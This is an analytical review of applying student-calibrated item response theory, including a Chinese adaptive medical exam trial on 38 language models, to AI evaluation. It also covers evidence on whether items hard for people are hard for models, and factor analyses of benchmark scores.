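Between July and September 2025, 38 language models each answered every question in the bank and, separately, took one adaptive test. They ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers prompted each model to output only the letter of its answer and used settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. The table shows selected results.

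| Model | Right answers, whole bank | Score, whole bank | Items in the adaptive test | Right answers, adaptive test | Score, adaptive test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 90.7% | 2.25 | 73 | 90.4% | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro | 90.7% | 2.24 | 69 | 89.9% | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 1.75 | 52 | 86.5% | 1.70 |
| GPT-4 | 78.7% | 1.29 | 38 | 78.9% | 1.31 |
| GLM-4 | 61.5% | 0.44 | 24 | 62.5% | 0.41 |
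| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 0.25 | 23 | 56.5% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.1% | −0.18 | 24 | 62.5% | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5% | −0.79 | 29 | 34.5% | −0.86 |

The adaptive tests used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank. Their scores had a correlation of 0.988 with the whole-bank scores, and they ranked all 38 models in the same order (rank correlation 1.0). A model's adaptive and whole-bank scores typically differed by 0.150.

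Zheng and colleagues also scored each model on 100 random sets of items, each as long as the model's adaptive test, and averaged the results. These averages were 0.130 too low overall, compared with 0.033 for the adaptive scores, and the shortfall was largest for strong models. Random selection also ranked o1 third instead of first, which they consider an important failure. But o1's lead over Gemini Pro on the whole bank works out to a single question out of 2,815, so the order of those two matters little.

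Compared with answering the whole bank, the adaptive test cut the average model's time from 6.85 hours to 8.4 minutes and its use of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) from 1.77 million to 0.03 million. The drop in cost per model reported in the paper's abstract, from about $1,475 to under $5, is a projection for a benchmark the size of Med-HALT. At the same price per question, this bank would cost about $70 per model and the adaptive test about $1. Any 37-item test would save about as much, so adaptive selection should be credited only with the precision it adds over a random test of the same length.

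### What the agreement between the two scores shows

The correlation of 0.988 between the adaptive score and the whole-bank score is evidence that a short test can stand in for a long one, but not that the students' scale suits language models. Both scores rely on item properties estimated from students. If every item were easier for language models by the same amount, both scores would be too high by that amount and would agree just as well.

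On average, the adaptive scores were not well above the whole-bank scores, so the computer can't have mostly picked items that were unusually easy for language models.

The whole-bank score is also a much simpler quantity than it looks. Because the items have such similar properties, the score is almost entirely determined by the percentage of right answers. If p is the share of the bank that a model answers correctly, then

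score ≈ ln(p / (1 − p)) / 1.01 − 0.01

For o1, which got 90.69% right, this gives 2.24, and the published score is 2.25. For Qwen2.5-7B, which got 53.00% right, it gives 0.11, and the published score is 0.10. The scores put the models in the same order as the percentages, so the whole-bank ranking hardly depends on the student calibration. That makes the ranking a reliable benchmark for the short test, but a poor check on whether the item difficulties are right for language models.

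The difficulties matter more in the adaptive test, because it selects the exceptional items. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-3B each answered 15 of 24 items correctly, yet GLM-4 scored 0.41 and Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.24. Under the 2PL, this can happen only if the two models got items with different properties. If the discriminations were similar, GLM-4's items must have been harder by about 0.7 on average, more than three times the standard deviation of difficulty in the bank. The paper doesn't list the items each model received, so readers can't check this.

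Zheng and colleagues also cite as evidence a correlation of 0.912 between the percentage of right answers on the adaptive test and the percentage on the whole bank. But this correlation should be weak in a well-targeted adaptive test, where nearly everyone gets about half the items right. The six strongest models got between 85% and 90% of their adaptive items right, and the high correlation is a sign that the computer couldn't find items hard enough for them.

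The researchers also checked the adaptive scores against 141 open-ended medical questions from a benchmark called LLMEval-Med, which they gave to the 34 models still available in February 2026. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and the medical model Baichuan-M3, graded the answers. The adaptive scores correlated 0.829 with GPT-5.2's grades and 0.831 with Baichuan-M3's. This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence that the item properties calibrated on students apply to language models, since the models ranged from tiny to state-of-the-art and almost any sensible measure of medical knowledge would separate them. The plain percentage correct might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

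### The perfect ranking

The paper's most striking result, a rank correlation of 1.0, is hard to reconcile with its own error figures. To rank 38 models correctly, a test must put all 37 pairs of neighboring models in the right order. In the published table, the models in 12 of those pairs are within 0.01 of each other on the whole-bank scale. Yi-Lightning and Yi-Spark differ by two questions out of 2,815, and Qwen-Max and Qwen2.5-72B answered the same percentage correctly to two decimal places.

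Suppose each adaptive score has an independent error of about 0.150. The difference between two scores then has an error of 0.150 × √2, or about 0.21. If the better model is ahead by 0.01, it will score higher on the adaptive test only about 52% of the time. Eight of the 12 close pairs are separate from one another, and the other four form a run of five models, which could be ranked in 120 orders. The chance of ranking all of them correctly is therefore about 1 in 2⁸ × 120, or 1 in 30,000. Accounting for the gaps of 0.01 raises that chance slightly, and including the other close neighbors lowers it.

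But the published errors don't look independent. The eight strongest models all scored higher on the adaptive test than on the whole bank, and 13 models in a row further down the table scored lower. When models next to each other in the ranking have similar errors, they are less likely to swap places.

The errors are also smaller than the stopping rule would suggest. A test that stops at a standard error of 0.316 should typically miss by about 0.3, twice the reported 0.150. The whole-bank scores of the 38 models have a standard deviation of about 0.77, so errors of 0.3 would give a correlation of about 0.92 between short-test and whole-bank scores, instead of 0.988. The same research group used this threshold with students in *Developing Computerized Adaptive Testing for a National Health Professionals Exam* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between short-test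 scores and total exam scores.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the perfect order to clear gaps between groups of models. That accounts for the order of the groups but not for the order within them, and the paper gives no other explanation. The published figures aren't enough to identify the cause without each model's answers to individual items, which the researchers offer only on request because the bank is confidential. The documentation for *BenchmarkCAT*, the software they released, doesn't include the trial's item properties or answers. It lists seven methods of estimating ability but not EAP, the one used in the trial.

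### Where the assumption checks came from

Zheng and colleagues checked for unidimensionality and local independence only in the students' answers. They used exploratory factor analysis to find the fewest underlying factors that explain the correlations between items. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers the factor explains. The first two eigenvalues were 25.30 and 3.35, a ratio of 7.55. A ratio above 3 is a common rule of thumb for accepting a single ability. After accounting for ability, no pair of items had a leftover correlation above 0.20.

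Neither the paper nor its appendices give the number of items in this analysis, and it may be much smaller than 2,815. Han and colleagues had analyzed a single 300-item version of the exam, taken by 44,332 students, and the eigenvalues they reported, 25.294 and 3.345, match the paper's to within rounding.

The first eigenvalue, 25.3, also suggests that the check covered one version of the exam, about a tenth of the bank. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of items, so 25.3 is about 8% of the variation in 300 items but 0.9% in 2,815. In a bank of 2,815 items with discriminations near 1, the first eigenvalue should be in the hundreds. The other items may well be just as one-dimensional, but the published figures don't show it.

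The earlier papers on the student exam add some further cautions:

- Han and colleagues found seven pairs of items, out of 44,850, with leftover correlations above 0.20. That is very few, but the later paper reports none.
- They also found that the 3PL, which allows for guessing, fitted the students' answers better than the 2PL used in the trial. The improvement was small. Guessing matters most for weak test-takers, and the weakest language model got 31.5% right on items where blind guessing would give 20%.
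- They couldn't test for DIF even among students, because their data had no demographic information.
- When Xu and colleagues built an adaptive test for students from 300 exam items, only 121 survived their checks of dimensionality, local dependence, fit and discrimination. They required a discrimination above 0.50, and the bank used for language models includes items as low as 0.44.

Xu and colleagues also tried a selection rule that kept each student's test in line with the exam's content plan. Zheng and colleagues describe no such rule for the language models, and the computer chose their items by information alone. A model's test averaged 37 items for a whole medical curriculum, so it could easily miss several subjects.

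Even perfect checks on students would leave the main question open, because abilities that are correlated in students may not be correlated in language models. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports that models with similar total scores can differ in the subjects they master.

### A bank too easy for strong models

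The bank has almost no items near the level of the best models. o1 scored 2.25 on the whole bank, while the hardest item has a difficulty of 1.44. Item difficulties have a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so at most about 4% of the items can have a difficulty of 1 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The table shows how this affects a test. A typical item has the bank's average difficulty and discrimination, and the hardest item is assumed to have average discrimination. The last column gives the number of typical items needed to reduce the standard error to 0.316.

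| Share of the bank answered correctly | Ability | Chance of answering the hardest item correctly | Information from a typical item | Typical items needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 19% | 0.255 | 35 |
| 73% | 1 | 39% | 0.199 | 45 |
| 90.7% (o1) | 2.25 | 69% | 0.086 | 105 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 81% | 0.048 | 186 |
| 97% | 3.4 | 88% | 0.030 | 303 |
| 99% | 4.5 | 96% | 0.010 | 891 |

o1 needed 73 items instead of 105 because the computer could pick out the harder and more discriminating ones. Models near the middle of the scale needed as few as 23. To reach the threshold that quickly, their items must have had discriminations of about 1.25 or more, three standard deviations above the bank's average. So the short tests depended on a small and unusual part of the bank.

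Under the 2PL formulas with a standard normal prior, a model that answered all 2,815 items correctly would still have a standard error of a little under 0.4, so it would never reach the threshold.

Mistakes in the bank also distort scores most at the top of the scale. o1 missed 7 of its 73 adaptive items. If the keyed answer to one of those was wrong or disputed, correcting it would raise o1's score by more than 0.1, which is larger than the gap between o1 and the third-placed model on the whole bank.

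### How newer models do on medical exams

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer models have done better on similar exams. There are no published results for the newer models on this question bank, so the two groups can only be compared indirectly.

Models released by August 2025 were already close to the maximum score on Japan's national medical licensing exam. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 793 questions from the exam. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and no two differed by a statistically significant amount. On the 400-question 2026 exam, Kimi K2.6 got 384 right and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 got 383 each, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

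Models also score very high on other healthcare exams. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, used the January 2026 Spanish exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best score was 94.8%, and all 12 model configurations answered the same 80.7% of the items correctly, so those items couldn't help rank them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.86% of 1,273 medical exam questions right in October 2026. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark based on the US licensing exam.

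These percentages don't carry over directly to the Chinese bank. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2% on the Japanese test but only 90.1% on the Chinese items, where the prompt also told it to answer with only a letter. Not every medical benchmark is close to its ceiling, either. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that only the licensing-exam benchmark was saturated, with a best score of 94.7%. On MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exams, the best model was still behind human experts.

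Still, a model that got 95% to 97% of the Chinese bank right would need roughly 190 to 300 typical items to match the precision o1 reached with 73. Careful selection would reduce that number, but it can't add hard questions the bank lacks. The bank would remain useful for small models, which are near the middle of its scale. To rank the leading models, it would need many harder items, and their difficulties would be hard to estimate if nearly all the students got them wrong.

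### The score as an operational index

Zheng and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models aren't students. They treat the score as an operational index, a standardized summary of how a model performs on this bank under fixed conditions, without claiming that the model has a single human-like trait called medical ability. The models are placed on a scale defined by students. The researchers also say that the score doesn't measure clinical ability. They warn that a model can answer complex items while missing basic safety-critical ones, and suggest adding a set of safety questions that every model must pass.

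This is a reasonable defense of the whole-bank score. The score is nearly equivalent to the percentage correct, so anyone who cares about performance on these 2,815 items can use it without a theory of what goes on inside a model.

The adaptive score needs more support, even if it is treated only as an operational index. It uses about 37 answers to predict how a model would do on the other 2,778 items, and the prediction relies on each item's recorded difficulty and discrimination. Those values have to hold for language models, at least on average over the items that the computer selects, and the reported standard error has to hold for them too.

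The trial is encouraging on the first point, because the adaptive scores were close to the whole-bank scores. But each model took only one adaptive test. A direct check would be to give the same model several adaptive tests from separate parts of the bank and see whether its scores differ by about as much as the standard error predicts.

The operational reading also limits comparisons with people. On the students' scale, a score of 2.25 would put o1 ahead of about 99% of them. That may well be true of the number of questions it would answer correctly in this bank, but concluding that it knows more medicine than those students requires measurement invariance between students and models, which the trial didn't test.

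The 38 models gave about 107,000 answers to the full bank, enough for a first test that compares how many models got each item right with the item's difficulty for students. The paper doesn't report this comparison. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón made a similar one for the Spanish exams and found a correlation of only 0.40 between how easy the items were for people and for models.

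## Whether the questions that are hard for people are hard for models

When an item bank is calibrated on students, a model's adaptive score depends on whether the items that are hard for students are also hard for models. Several studies have compared item difficulty for students and models on other exams, and most found only weak agreement, partly because strong models answer nearly every item correctly and leave few errors to compare. How much weak agreement harms the scores depends on how the items differ.

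### How items can differ between students and models

The simplest possibility is a constant shift, where every item is easier for models by the same amount. This distorts comparisons with students but doesn't change the models' ranking or standard errors. Answers alone can't reveal such a shift, because a(θ − (b − 1)) equals a((θ + 1) − b). Lowering the difficulty b of every item by one unit has the same effect on the answers as raising the ability θ of every model by one unit.

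The order of difficulty can also change, with some items becoming easier for models and others harder. If these changes are random, with a standard deviation of one unit, they largely cancel out. In a test of 36 matched items, they add an error of about 1/√36, or 0.17, which raises the standard error from 0.316 to about 0.36. Changes that affect a whole topic don't cancel out if a test has many items on that topic.

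When the order of item difficulty differs between students and models, an adaptive test can also score strong models too high and weak models too low. Suppose the difficulties for students and for models have the same spread and correlate at 0.4. An item one unit harder than average for students is then, on average, only 0.4 units harder than average for models. A model with an ability of 0.4 gets about half of such items right, and the test scores it at about 1 because it uses the student difficulties. On items of average difficulty, the same model would score about 0.4.

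The scores in the Chinese trial are stretched slightly in this direction. The strongest model, o1, scored 0.17 higher on its adaptive test than on the whole bank, and the weakest scored 0.07 lower. This could be chance, and student difficulty did seem to carry over to some extent. Qwen2.5-3B got a much larger share of its adaptive items right than of the whole bank, as one would expect if items easy for students were also easy for the model.

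Finally, an item's discrimination can differ between students and models. If the recorded discrimination is 1.5 but the value for models is 0.75, each answer carries a quarter of the information the computer counts. Ignoring the prior, a reported standard error of 0.316 should then be about 0.63. If some discriminations change more than others, the computer also weights the answers incorrectly, and it may choose items that separate students well but hardly separate models.

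### The Spanish specialty exams

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison for medical knowledge, using the Spanish specialty-training exams of January 2026. For each item, they compared human facility, the share of candidates who answered correctly among those who gave an answer, with model facility, the share of 12 model configurations that answered correctly. They had complete data for 828 four-option items.

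The 12 configurations came from four models. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 at one level each. They tested each of these six setups with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt. Each configuration answered the exams once.

| Exam | Items | Average human facility | Average model facility | Rank correlation |
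| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The correlation was lowest in medicine, where the models did best, and highest in psychology, where they did worst. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern. All 12 configurations got 668 items (80.7%) right, so model facility on those items is 100% however hard they were for people. Four exams are too few to be sure of the pattern, and the researchers don't treat the differences between exams as established.

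On 147 items, every configuration was right but fewer than half of the candidates who answered were. There were no items that at least 80% of candidates got right but most configurations missed.

### What the simulation assumes

To find out whether the ceiling alone could explain the low correlation, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that find the same items hard as people do but are abler by the same amount on every item. The simulation works roughly as follows:

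1. Turn each item's human facility into a difficulty. If 40% of candidates got an item right, the log odds of a right answer are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.
2. Add the same advantage to every item, and set its size so that the simulated models' average facility matches the real 93.2%. About 2.4 logits would do this, which raises the chance on the 40% item to 88%.
3. Draw right and wrong answers for 12 configurations. If each has an 88% chance and they answer independently, all 12 will be right about 22% of the time.
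4. Compute the correlation and count the items that were hard for people but perfect for models. Repeat 2,000 times.

The average simulated correlation was 0.63, with 95% of runs between 0.59 and 0.66. So even if models and people found exactly the same items hard, the ceiling and the small number of configurations would keep the correlation well below 1. But none of the 2,000 runs produced a correlation as low as the observed 0.40. The simulation also predicted 51 items (range 40 to 63) that most people missed and every configuration got right, but there were actually 147. The conclusion held when the researchers changed the discrimination, added a guessing floor or moved the advantage up or down by one logit. The simulation also predicted that no items would be easy for people and hard for models, so their absence from the real data is not evidence either way.

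However, the 12 configurations probably don't behave like 12 separate test-takers. If GPT-5.2 doesn't know a fact, most of its six configurations will probably miss the item. Errors are then concentrated on fewer items, and more items have perfect scores.

The published counts suggest that the simulation didn't fully capture this. At least 217 items had a human facility below 50%, counting the 147 that every configuration got right and 70 others on which the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. But the real models made errors on only 160 items. Even if all 160 were among the 217, the other 57 would have had perfect scores, more than the 51 the simulation predicts. The simulated models must therefore have made errors on more items than the real ones did.

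The real errors could be concentrated because some items are hard for models in general but not for people, or because configurations of the same model share the same gaps. Only the first explanation would count against using student difficulties, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

A smaller comparison suggests that the overlap between configurations matters. When the researchers kept only the best configuration from each company, the correlation was 0.32. They don't give a simulated figure for these two models. A rough calculation that gives about 0.64 for 12 independent configurations gives about 0.3 for two independent models that each get 95% of items right, so these two models alone show no clear sign that the order of difficulty differs from the human one.

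Missing images also distorted the comparison. The researchers sent the models the images for the medical exam but not those for 24 nursing and pharmacy items. These items make up 3% of the total but account for about 12% of the models' errors. Those errors are weak evidence of how hard the items are for a model that can see the images.

The models' wrong answers looked fairly similar to the candidates'. When a configuration made an error, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time. If the models had picked wrong options in proportion to their popularity among candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%.

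The researchers had only overall counts of candidates' answers, not each person's answers, so they couldn't run a formal test of measurement invariance or estimate how well each item separates candidates. They also didn't repeat any runs to see how much the models' answers vary. The study shows that how hard a question is for people predicts some of the models' errors, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining disagreement is a real difference between people and models.

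### Other exams that models answered

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models, from the small Llama2-7B to GPT-5, as a group of students. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers and compared the resulting item difficulties with those for real students. The correlation was only 0.13 for 667 items from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each tried out on more than 300 medical students. It was 0.39 for math items from the SAT, a US college admission test, and about 0.3 for two sets of reading and writing items.

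The ceiling was a problem here too, because most of the medical items were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Even so, how hard an item was for students hardly predicted how hard it was for models. Of the third of items that were hardest for students, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models, and the published totals imply that the share was about 78% for the other two-thirds. The gap would probably be larger if the order of difficulty were the same for both groups.

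Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the medical items, or close copies, during training, which would make the items easy for a model however hard they were for students. Llama2-7B got 71% of the medical items right but only 40% of the Cambridge English reading items in the same study. Models are less likely to have seen the items in the Chinese bank, which is confidential, or the Spanish exams, which were new in January 2026.

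A smaller German study found no relationship. Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, gave six models 207 orthopedics items, each answered by about 180 students. For every model, the correlation between whether it answered an item correctly and the share of students who did was between −0.07 and 0.07. With 207 items, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so a weak relationship is still possible.

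There is also some reason to doubt the German data. The significance level reported for the difference between Ortho GPT and DeepSeek-R1 is possible only if Ortho GPT got over 110 more of the 207 items right than DeepSeek-R1 did. DeepSeek-R1 would then have scored below 50%, although it got 96% of the USMLE items right in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues. Some of its answers may have been recorded wrongly, which would hide any relationship with difficulty. Such errors wouldn't explain why the stronger models show no relationship either.

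The best agreement comes from college algebra. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) found that item properties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those estimated from students' answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.87 for difficulty from that work. The typical error in difficulty was still 1.90, on items that ranged only from −2 to 2, so GPT-3.5 reproduced the order of difficulty well but not the values. Algebra may be a favorable case, and GPT-3.5 was probably close enough to the students' level to make informative errors.

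Two other studies of models' answers suggest that the agreement is weak. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of competition math problems and difficulties estimated from 35 models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. Both used general measures of human difficulty, which may be less accurate than the share of test-takers who got an item right.

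| Study | Items | Models | Correlation with human difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| García-Hidalgo and colleagues | 828 Spanish health exam items | 12 configurations of 4 models | 0.40 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 667 US medical items | 21 | 0.13 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1,385 SAT math items | 21 | 0.39 |
| Pohlmann and colleagues | 207 German orthopedics items | 6, each compared separately | −0.07 to 0.07 |
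| *RIDE* | Competition math problems | 35 | 0.34 |
| Liu, Bhandari and Pardos | College algebra items | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 |

These correlations aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how close the models came to a perfect score and how much the items varied in difficulty. The three medical studies all found correlations of 0.40 or lower, but only the Spanish one estimates what correlation to expect if the order of difficulty were the same for people and models.

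### Brazilian exam scores on the human scale

Like the Chinese trial, Taschetto and Fileto's *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* applies a human calibration to models without first testing whether it holds for them. They gave ten models the 2022 and 2023 editions of the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and scored the answers with the official 3PL item properties. They then fitted a second calibration to candidates' answers, with separate abilities for mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages.

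The second calibration shows that a single score can hide a large difference between models in one subject. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 got nearly the same share of items right, 74.9% and 75.4%. But in mathematics GPT-4o scored −0.42 and DeepSeek R1 scored 1.69, on a scale where candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. An adaptive test that happened to pick many mathematics items would rank DeepSeek R1 far ahead.

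GPT-4o's profile would be unusual in a person. It scored 1.79 in natural sciences, 2.21 higher than in mathematics. The two abilities correlate at 0.42 among human candidates, so about 2% of them would have a gap at least that large in the same direction.

Llama 4 Scout got fewer mathematics items right than Llama 4 Maverick (27% versus 32%) but received a much higher score (0.80 versus −0.62). Either the published table contains a mistake or Scout's few right answers were on items that the human calibration weights heavily. If the scores are correct, someone would need to check whether those items deserve the same weight for models.

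Mathematics was the hardest subject for both people and models, and human sciences were easier for both. This partial agreement across subjects doesn't show that items within a subject have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

### Guessing difficulty and imitating students

Other studies ask a model to estimate how hard an item is for students. These estimates are useful for writing exams, but they aren't direct evidence about an item bank used to test models, because a model can solve an item easily and still correctly judge that students would struggle with it.

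Li, Chen and colleagues also gave the models each item with its correct answer and asked them to rate its difficulty. Across all models and exams, the ratings correlated with student difficulty at 0.28 on average. On the medical items, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.36, well above the 0.13 for difficulties based on the models' own answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were for students.

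In a third type of study, models answer as if they were particular people. Zhou and colleagues had models imitate 536 middle-school students on 15 fraction items. With no student profiles, the item difficulties based on Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those for the real students. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the prompt described which skills each student had mastered and the mix of profiles matched the real students. Prompting can therefore make a model imitate students better, but this doesn't make student difficulties valid for a model that is trying to answer correctly.

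Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 fictional respondents simulated by one model. The 14 questions asked respondents to rate their own digital skills, so there were no right answers. The model's responses had high internal consistency, at about 0.94, but it almost never chose the lowest rating, which people used in 14% to 22% of their responses. When the researchers estimated item difficulties from the model's responses, scanning for malware was still the hardest task, but it was 5.6 and 8.7 logits above the average in the two parts of the survey, three to four times the whole range of difficulties for people. A self-rating survey is only indirect evidence about knowledge tests, but this one shows that consistent answers don't guarantee that a human calibration fits.

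### Data that would identify the difference

To find out how a bank's items differ for models, researchers need each model's answer to each item, along with the difficulties and discriminations estimated from students. They can then estimate the same properties from the models' answers and compare them:

- If there is only a constant shift, a plot of model difficulties against student difficulties is a straight line with a slope of 1, apart from sampling error. The height of the line depends on where each scale has its zero, so it doesn't show whether the items became easier or the models are abler.
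- If the order has changed, the points scatter around the line by more than sampling error can explain. Researchers can remove the common shift first and then look for the items that still differ, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did when comparing languages.
- If discriminations have changed, the chance of a right answer rises more steeply or less steeply with ability than it does for students. Group totals can't show this, because researchers need to compare weak and strong models on the same item.

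A line with a slope other than 1 is harmless if the discriminations change in inverse proportion to the slope, because then only the unit of the scale differs.

A comparison with few models is imprecise. Suppose 38 models have abilities spread like the students', and a well-matched item has a discrimination of 1. Even if the models' abilities were known exactly, the standard error would be about 0.36 for the item's difficulty and 0.43 for its discrimination. That is too imprecise to detect a half-unit shift in a single item's difficulty, or to distinguish a discrimination of 1 from one of 0.5. Several versions of the same model would add less information than the same number of separate models.

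The same data can still show how much student and model difficulties differ across a whole bank. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, and sampling error alone would produce one of 0.36, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 0.48. The Chinese trial's 107,000 answers would allow this calculation across 2,815 items. Items that nearly every model gets right would contribute little, so weaker models are needed as well as the leading ones.

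### Whether to use human tests on AI at all

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a human test is an instrument calibrated for a particular population. Giving it to a model produces a number, but the number doesn't have the same meaning without measurement invariance between people and models. Their simplified formula for an answer is

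X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the trait and ε is noise. The intercept α corresponds to how easy the item is, and the loading λ to its discrimination. A weaker form of invariance requires only the loadings to match. Without testing invariance, they say, researchers can't read a model's score as evidence of the same trait that it measures in people.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of human-like traits. Their main empirical example is personality tests. In earlier work, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), a standard factor model didn't adequately fit models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The objection is weaker for medical knowledge, because a medical item has a right answer, and someone may care whether a model can give it even if the model gets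 there differently from a student.

In *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue for adaptive testing because large benchmarks are expensive, contain faulty items and weight easy and hard questions equally. In one earlier study they cite, ranking systems on 50 well-chosen items out of nearly 1,000 gave almost the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They also expect a single statistical model to be able to describe different language models, because these have similar designs, training methods and data.

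The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither supports using item difficulties estimated from students for models without checking them. Zhuang and colleagues say that item properties are often specific to the group taking the test, and that people and models often find different things hard. They propose estimating the properties from models' answers, and leave open whether AI will eventually need its own "Machine Psychometrics".

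The distinction matters for their suggestion to detect leaked questions by looking for models that get hard items right and easier ones wrong. If the difficulties are estimated from students, this check could flag a model that was never trained on the questions but for which different items are hard. The difficulties would have to be estimated from models that weren't trained on the questions.

The main remaining disagreement is whether models can share one scale with each other. Sühr and colleagues argue that this can't be assumed, even when no people are involved. They note, for example, that MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A developer could raise a model's average by training it on law, without making it better at chemistry or more capable in general. Estimating item properties from models instead of students wouldn't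 solve this problem if different models have different strengths.

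## Factor analyses of models' benchmark totals

If models that are good at one kind of question are nearly always good at the others, a single ability score describes them well. An easy way to check this is to compare models' total scores on whole benchmarks, because many of these are public. Most studies of these totals have found one dominant factor. This is good evidence that a single number can separate weak models from strong ones, but much weaker evidence that a bank of individual items measures one ability, especially among models of similar strength.

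### How researchers count the factors

Factor analysis can be applied to benchmark totals just as it is to single items, by treating each benchmark as one test. Each test has a loading, which shows how closely it follows a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Factor analysis treats any variation the factors don't explain as specific to each test. Principal component analysis (PCA), a related method, doesn't separate shared variation from test-specific variation, so its first component also includes some of the latter.

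Deciding how many factors to keep is harder, because even random data contain chance correlations. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random datasets with the same number of models and tests as the real data. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in, typically, 95% of the random datasets. Kaiser's rule is cruder and keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the amount of variation a single test contributes.

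### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. They kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word). The three accounted for 82% of the variance, and the largest for only 33%. Larger models tended to score higher on all three. But models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modeling (−0.50), which a single ability can't explain. The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models.

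In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

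Parallel analysis suggested one factor here, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations poorly. Ilić and Gignac accepted a model with a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Parallel analysis keeps one factor when no second factor stands out from chance by this measure, even if one factor doesn't explain all the correlations.

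### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find an even larger first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks.

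Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis again kept one factor. Zhu then predicted each benchmark from the other 11, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, which predicted best, three factors did slightly better. On the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of about 1. With tree-based methods, one factor did better. The factors that parallel analysis discards may therefore contain some useful information, but not much.

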